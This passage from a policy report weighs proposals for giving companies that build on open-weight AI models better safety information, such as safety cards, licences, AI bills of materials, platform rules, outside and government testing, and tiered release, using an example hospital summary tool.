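The company can safely skip the other 95% only if the releaser is right about it and fine-tuning hasn't moved the problem elsewhere. The company could check this by testing a few thousand ordinary records and still save most of the work.

Test cases and scoring code would save less review time but would help with every update. If the releaser also published the result for each case, the company could run the same cases on its own copy and read only those where its results differ from the releaser's. In a set of 5,000 cases, that might leave 100 to read. The company would also learn right away whether it had set the model up correctly.

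Releasers could also spare builders from repeating the same general tests. If 1,000 companies build on a model and each spends 100 hours measuring how the standard four-bit version handles harmful requests, together they spend 100,000 hours on a test the releaser could run once. Companies that fine-tune the model would still have to measure the effect of their own changes, but they could compare their results with the releaser's.

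A list of the public test sets that the releaser found in its training data would save fewer hours than any of these. But the releaser can make the list by searching that data, and the hospital company couldn't reconstruct it with any amount of testing.

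## Which proposals would give builders better information?

Proposals for better safety information differ mainly in who would do the work. Some rely on the releaser to write more, and others on a platform, an outside tester or a government.

| Proposal | What a builder would gain | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety card | Parent models, origins of safety training, observed failures | The releaser |
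| Revised licence | Visible rules on use, and notice of changes | Anyone who redistributes a modified model |
| Component lists and signed cards | Searchable ancestry, and proof that a card belongs to a file | Releasers and people who make copies |
| Platform requirements | A minimum card for every model on the site | The platform and its uploaders |
| Division of duties | A clear idea of whom to ask | Each company in the chain |
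| Commissioned tests | Results from someone other than the releaser | The releaser |
| Fast government assessments | Independent results within days | Taxpayers |
| Tiered release | More testing before the download opens | The releaser, and builders who wait |

### A standard safety card

Chae and colleagues, whose survey found many vague disclaimers on popular model cards, have drafted a safety card for open-weight models. The card puts a model's origins ahead of its test scores, because they think nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which other models influenced it.

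The releaser first lists the exact version of each parent model and states whether it merged any of them. It then names any models that influenced the new one without contributing weights, for example by writing training examples or scoring replies, and estimates how much of the training data came from them.

The releaser then records whether the feedback at each stage of safety training came from people or from an AI model. If an AI model scored the replies, the releaser names it and states what share of the scores people checked. This could matter to the hospital company, because if the scoring model gave short answers higher scores, the new model might have learned to leave things out.

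The part on observed failures covers direct harmful requests, reworded ones, role-play, conversations that escalate over several turns, and known tricks for getting round refusals. The releaser states how large the test was, who graded it and when. The releaser also lists known failures, subjects it didn't test, and a contact for safety concerns, so that a pharmacist who finds the model confusing drug names, for example, would know where to report it.

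The card suits a chatbot better than the hospital tool. The medical section has a box for models that avoid "treatment or prescription instructions", but a discharge summary has to contain prescriptions. No entry covers how often a model omits facts, though a releaser could report this under known failures, where the only guidance is to be specific. Test scores are also optional, so a releaser could complete the recommended sections without publishing any error rates. The hospital company would probably learn more from one good error rate than from a full record of which models this one was built from.

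#### A specimen card

The card below is invented. It follows the template's main headings and adds the error rates the hospital company would want for its 27-billion-weight base model.

| Entry | Example-27B, version 1.2 (invented) | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Parent model | Example-27B-Base, version 1.0 | Look up the parent's known faults |
| Influence through outputs | Model A wrote 30% of the training conversations; Model A's own training data is unknown | Test for Model A's known faults too |
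| Safety training | Model B scored the replies; people checked 2% of the scores | Look for habits that Model B may have rewarded |
| Versions tested | Sixteen-bit and four-bit, without guardrails; the results below are for four-bit | Make the same four-bit copy |
| Harmful requests | Refused 940 of 1,000 direct requests, and 710 of 1,000 in role-play | Run the same requests on its fine-tuned copy |
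| Observed failures | Left out a key fact in 10 of 5,000 summaries of short documents, and 60 of 2,000 summaries of long ones | Have pharmacists concentrate on long records |
| Effect of harmless fine-tuning | Refusals of direct requests fell to 780 of 1,000 | Expect a drop, and measure it |
| Not tested | Drug interactions; languages other than English | Connect the tool to a drug database |
| Test cases and code | Public | Repeat the tests after each update |
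| Contact and next review | A monitored address; June 2027 | Report faults, and check for corrections in June |

The entry on observed failures would change the company's plans most. Suppose 5% of its patients have long records. At the rates on the card, about 34 of 10,000 summaries would have an omission, 19 from the 9,500 short records and 15 from the 500 long ones. Pharmacists could catch almost half of the omissions by checking only the 500 summaries of long records.

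The company would still have to confirm those rates with its fine-tuned copy and real patient records.

### A licence that refers to the card

Chae and colleagues also rewrote the Apache 2.0 licence for models. Under their version, anyone who distributes a modified model must state in a model card that they changed it. Anyone who distributes a model trained using the original or its outputs must begin the new model's name with the original's name. This would reveal many source models that are now undisclosed, although models trained on the outputs of several others would have long names.

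The licence also includes a list of forbidden uses, taken from Meta's policy for Llama 4, and the releaser can end the licence of anyone who seriously breaks it. A builder would therefore find the restrictions in the licence itself, whereas Alibaba's policy for Qwen is not in the model's licence.

The strongest objection is that few releasers and builders may want such a licence. The Open Source Initiative's definition doesn't allow restrictions on fields of use, so a licence with the new text would no longer count as open source. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups, warns in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that restrictive licences may push users towards more open alternatives, even if the restricted models are safer. Releasers also can't easily detect violations. Chae and colleagues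 reply that rules can shape behaviour without lawsuits, especially if platforms remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

The licence would also leave gaps in the safety information that builders receive. The releaser doesn't have to publish any test results, and if it does, people who pass on a modified model can drop them, though they must keep the original card's attribution notices. The builder also takes on some legal risk, because the releaser doesn't warrant that it obtained the training data lawfully, and the builder must cover certain claims that arise from using the model in countries that restrict it.

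### Component lists and signed cards

Software companies already check their component lists against CVE records. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026), advises organisations to produce and request such lists, including for open-source and AI software.

A list for AI also covers models and datasets. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) suggested about 50 entries, including a model's known limitations, the models its producer used for fine-tuning or distillation (training on another model's outputs), a checksum of the weights, and a link to records of known vulnerabilities. The hospital company's software could read such a list and alert staff when someone reports a flaw in a parent model.

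The G7 entries are voluntary. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that an optional list can't serve as a minimum and that some entries, such as "security controls", are too vague to compare. They suggest starting with a shorter list. They also expect many large developers to keep their models' ancestry and training data secret, and want each gap recorded as a "known unknown".

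Software that generates these lists automatically currently has little information to record. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports on lists generated for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The lists averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored below 47, because software can always fill in basics such as the model's name. The average was only 19.5% for entries that come from the model card, including limitations and safety risks.

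Software can recover some missing entries. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and type of modification were empty. They trained a program to infer these entries from a model's tags and settings file. The program raised the number of modification histories they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. A platform could use it to suggest entries when a volunteer uploads a copy. But a guess about the licence doesn't give the hospital company permission to use the model, and the program can't get error rates from settings files, which don't contain them.

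#### How a signature would help

Chae and colleagues suggest using cryptographic signatures to keep cards attached to models as people modify them. The releaser would put the checksum of the weights on the card and sign the card with a secret key. Anyone could then use the matching public key to confirm that the releaser wrote the card and that nobody had edited it since.

A volunteer's four-bit copy has a different checksum from the original, so the builder's software could warn that the releaser's results come from another file. The volunteer would sign a second card that refers to the first and describes the conversion. If someone else then fine-tuned the copy, they would add a third card.

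A similar method works for data that a releaser can't publish. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes recording a checksum and version for each dataset in place of the data. The hospital company could use these records to find out whether two models used the same version of a dataset, but it couldn't search them for its drug questions.

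A signature proves who wrote a card but doesn't show that the card is accurate. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that a component list covers what a system contains but can't fully capture how it behaves. They expect demand for these lists to come from customers, starting with contracts that require suppliers to know what is in their products. A hospital could put such a clause in its contract with the company. The company has no contract with the releaser, so it could comply only by choosing a model with a good enough list.

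### Minimum documentation on hosting platforms

Hugging Face is the one organisation that nearly all releasers and builders already deal with, and it could refuse to publish a model until the uploader completes a basic model card. The Partnership on AI describes a review before upload in which the platform checks that the documentation is complete, clear and includes advice on safe use, and that someone has tested the model appropriately.

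A platform could let anyone upload a model and ask for a fuller card only when people start using it, which would leave far fewer models to review. Erfan and colleagues counted 1,145,805 Hugging Face models created in 2025. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 191,000 hours, or more than 100 full-time staff for a year. A single review of each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads would take about 16,300 hours, or nine people for a year.

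In ten minutes, a reviewer can see that a card has a limitations section, but can't check whether the section is accurate. Uploaders could fill the required sections with the same disclaimers that builders find now. The Partnership on AI adds that a review before upload would slow developers who release frequent small changes, and could make the platform more like a publisher, with the responsibility that brings.

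Rewards might work better than refusals. Chae and colleagues suggest giving well-documented models badges and better placement in search results, and including safety in model rankings. These measures would give releasers a reason to write good model cards, but they would also reward cards that only look good.

### Dividing duties along the chain

The Partnership on AI developed its guidance from a workshop it held with the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2024. The guidance covers 15 measures and divides the work among releasers, people who adapt models, hosting platforms and builders. With a closed model, one company often fills several of these roles.

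For the hospital tool, the releaser would filter the training data, test the model and explain how to use it safely. The platform would help builders find that advice and act on reports of abuse. The hospital company would add safeguards for its own use and watch for mistakes. All three would give people a way to report incidents, and the volunteer who quantized the model would support them.

This division could help a company that doesn't know whom to ask, but it doesn't fill the gap in the hospital company's information. The releaser has the main duty to test, while adapters and builders have only a supporting one. If the releaser tests the original and the volunteer assumes that this is enough, nobody tests the four-bit copy before the hospital company downloads it. The Partnership on AI recognises this risk, and its guidance doesn't bind any of the companies.

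### Tests that the releaser commissions

A releaser can pay an outside group to test its model, as DeepSeek did with Concordia AI. Builders then get free test results from specialists who have no stake in the model's sales.

Concordia's fixed fee and full control over its report address much of the concern that paid testers will go easy on their clients. Under such terms, a releaser can still choose a lenient tester, limit the evaluation to risks it expects to do well on, or commission nothing when it expects bad results. The Partnership on AI also notes that outside evaluation needs a mature field of skilled testers to work well, and small releasers may not be able to afford existing testers.

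Releasers could make these reports much more useful to builders if the contract also required testers to test a standard four-bit copy of the model and check for ordinary failures, such as omissions from long documents. The extra work might be modest because testers would already have the model running.

### Government assessments within 72 hours

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) proposes that the US Department of Commerce publish an assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would do the assessments. At a minimum, it would test whether attackers can hijack the model when it acts as an agent, whether users can get around its refusals, and whether it censors political topics. Remler recommends a budget of at least $10–20 million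 a year.

The plan covers seven developers, including Alibaba, whose Qwen models CAISI has mostly not evaluated. If each developer made four major releases a year, the budget would be about $360,000 to $710,000 per release. That should pay for fairly thorough testing, including the hijacking tests relevant to the hospital tool.

Three days is very little time for an assessment. When Remler wrote in June, the department had published only three such assessments, all of them weeks or months after the model's release. CAISI needed a month for its July assessment of GLM-5.2. Remler argues that even a preliminary assessment is better than letting American companies adopt a model with no independent information. That argument is convincing for a standard set of automated tests, which staff can prepare in advance, but less convincing for faults that appear only in long use. A hurried "no problem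 found" could also give builders false confidence.

Like CAISI's existing reports on open-weight models, the plan leaves out American and European models, and it would probably cover only the largest version of each Chinese model.

A second proposal in the same report might reach more builders. NIST would write testing guidelines for American companies that host models from "foreign adversary" developers, and the hosts would publish their test results before offering a model. Builders could then compare hosts as well as models. Hosts would have to pay for the testing, so some might offer fewer models.

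### Tiered release

Under a tiered system, the more dangerous a model could be, the more evidence of safety its developer needs before opening it up. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes leaving most models open to everyone. For models above agreed risk thresholds, developers would either let only approved researchers download them, much as UK Biobank does with medical data, or let people use them in a closed environment without access to the weights.

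Testers would have time to find faults before thousands of companies depended on the model. A developer that approves each download also knows whom to warn about a fault. But the developer has to pay for vetting and monitoring, and builders have to wait longer for the model.

The main objection is that restrictions may do more harm than they prevent. NTIA, in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that the evidence didn't show whether restrictions on open weights were warranted. It recommended monitoring the risks and, where appropriate, compelling audits and disclosures. Open-weight models have become far more capable since then. Özcan and colleagues argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm is dangerous, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

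Neither side's argument is mainly about builders. The restricted tier is for researchers, so a company selling hospital software might not qualify, and a hospital that must keep its records on its own machines couldn't use a closed environment run by the developer. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never be safe to open. For models below the thresholds, which include most that a small company could run, tiered release wouldn't add any information unless developers also published what they found.

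### Would more disclosure help?

In 2011 the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that laws requiring companies to inform people mostly don't work. Few people read privacy notices, and fewer use them to make a decision. Companies have to pay to produce the documents, which is harder for small firms than large ones, and long forms make the important facts harder to notice.

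Chae and colleagues reply that these failures mostly concern consumers, whereas model card readers are technically skilled. They prefer voluntary standards, and add that governments may impose stricter rules if releasers don't adopt any.

This is only partly convincing. A builder has more reason than a shopper to read the documentation, and a medical-device maker has to review any fault list that exists. But the developers whom Tang and colleagues interviewed saw little sign that anyone read their safety sections, and a ten-person company may have no safety specialist. The proposed card also has well over a hundred boxes and blanks, so a builder could easily miss the one error rate it needs. A short first page listing the worst known failures would help, as long as someone other than the releaser chooses them.

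#### Flattering self-reports

Releasers have an incentive to describe their own models favourably. Some may publish impressive safety figures that have little to do with real safety, a practice critics call safetywashing. Chae and colleagues answer that selective disclosure is harder when the model card, usage policy and licence must agree, and that outside audits can check the claims.

The first proposal is weak because the same company writes all three documents and can make them agree without making them accurate. Audits are better, but outsiders will never audit most models. For unaudited models, public test cases and scoring code would help builders more than another declaration, because a releaser that expected builders to check its figures would have a reason to be careful.

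#### Small and volunteer releasers

Volunteers who quantize models can't run the tests that OpenAI runs, and might stop sharing their copies if a platform required those tests. Builders would then have fewer copies to choose from and would sometimes have to quantize models themselves.

Software can do the clerical part of the work. A platform can calculate a checksum, and a program like that of Ajibode and colleagues can suggest how someone made the copy. The volunteer would then only have to confirm the parent model, record the conversion settings and mark each safety test as done or not done.

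Letting releasers answer "not tested" keeps their burden low, but a large company could also use that answer to hide a result it disliked. The answer would still be more useful to a builder than a blank. A releaser that had measured omissions but signed a card marked "not tested" would be making a false statement, which is riskier than saying nothing.
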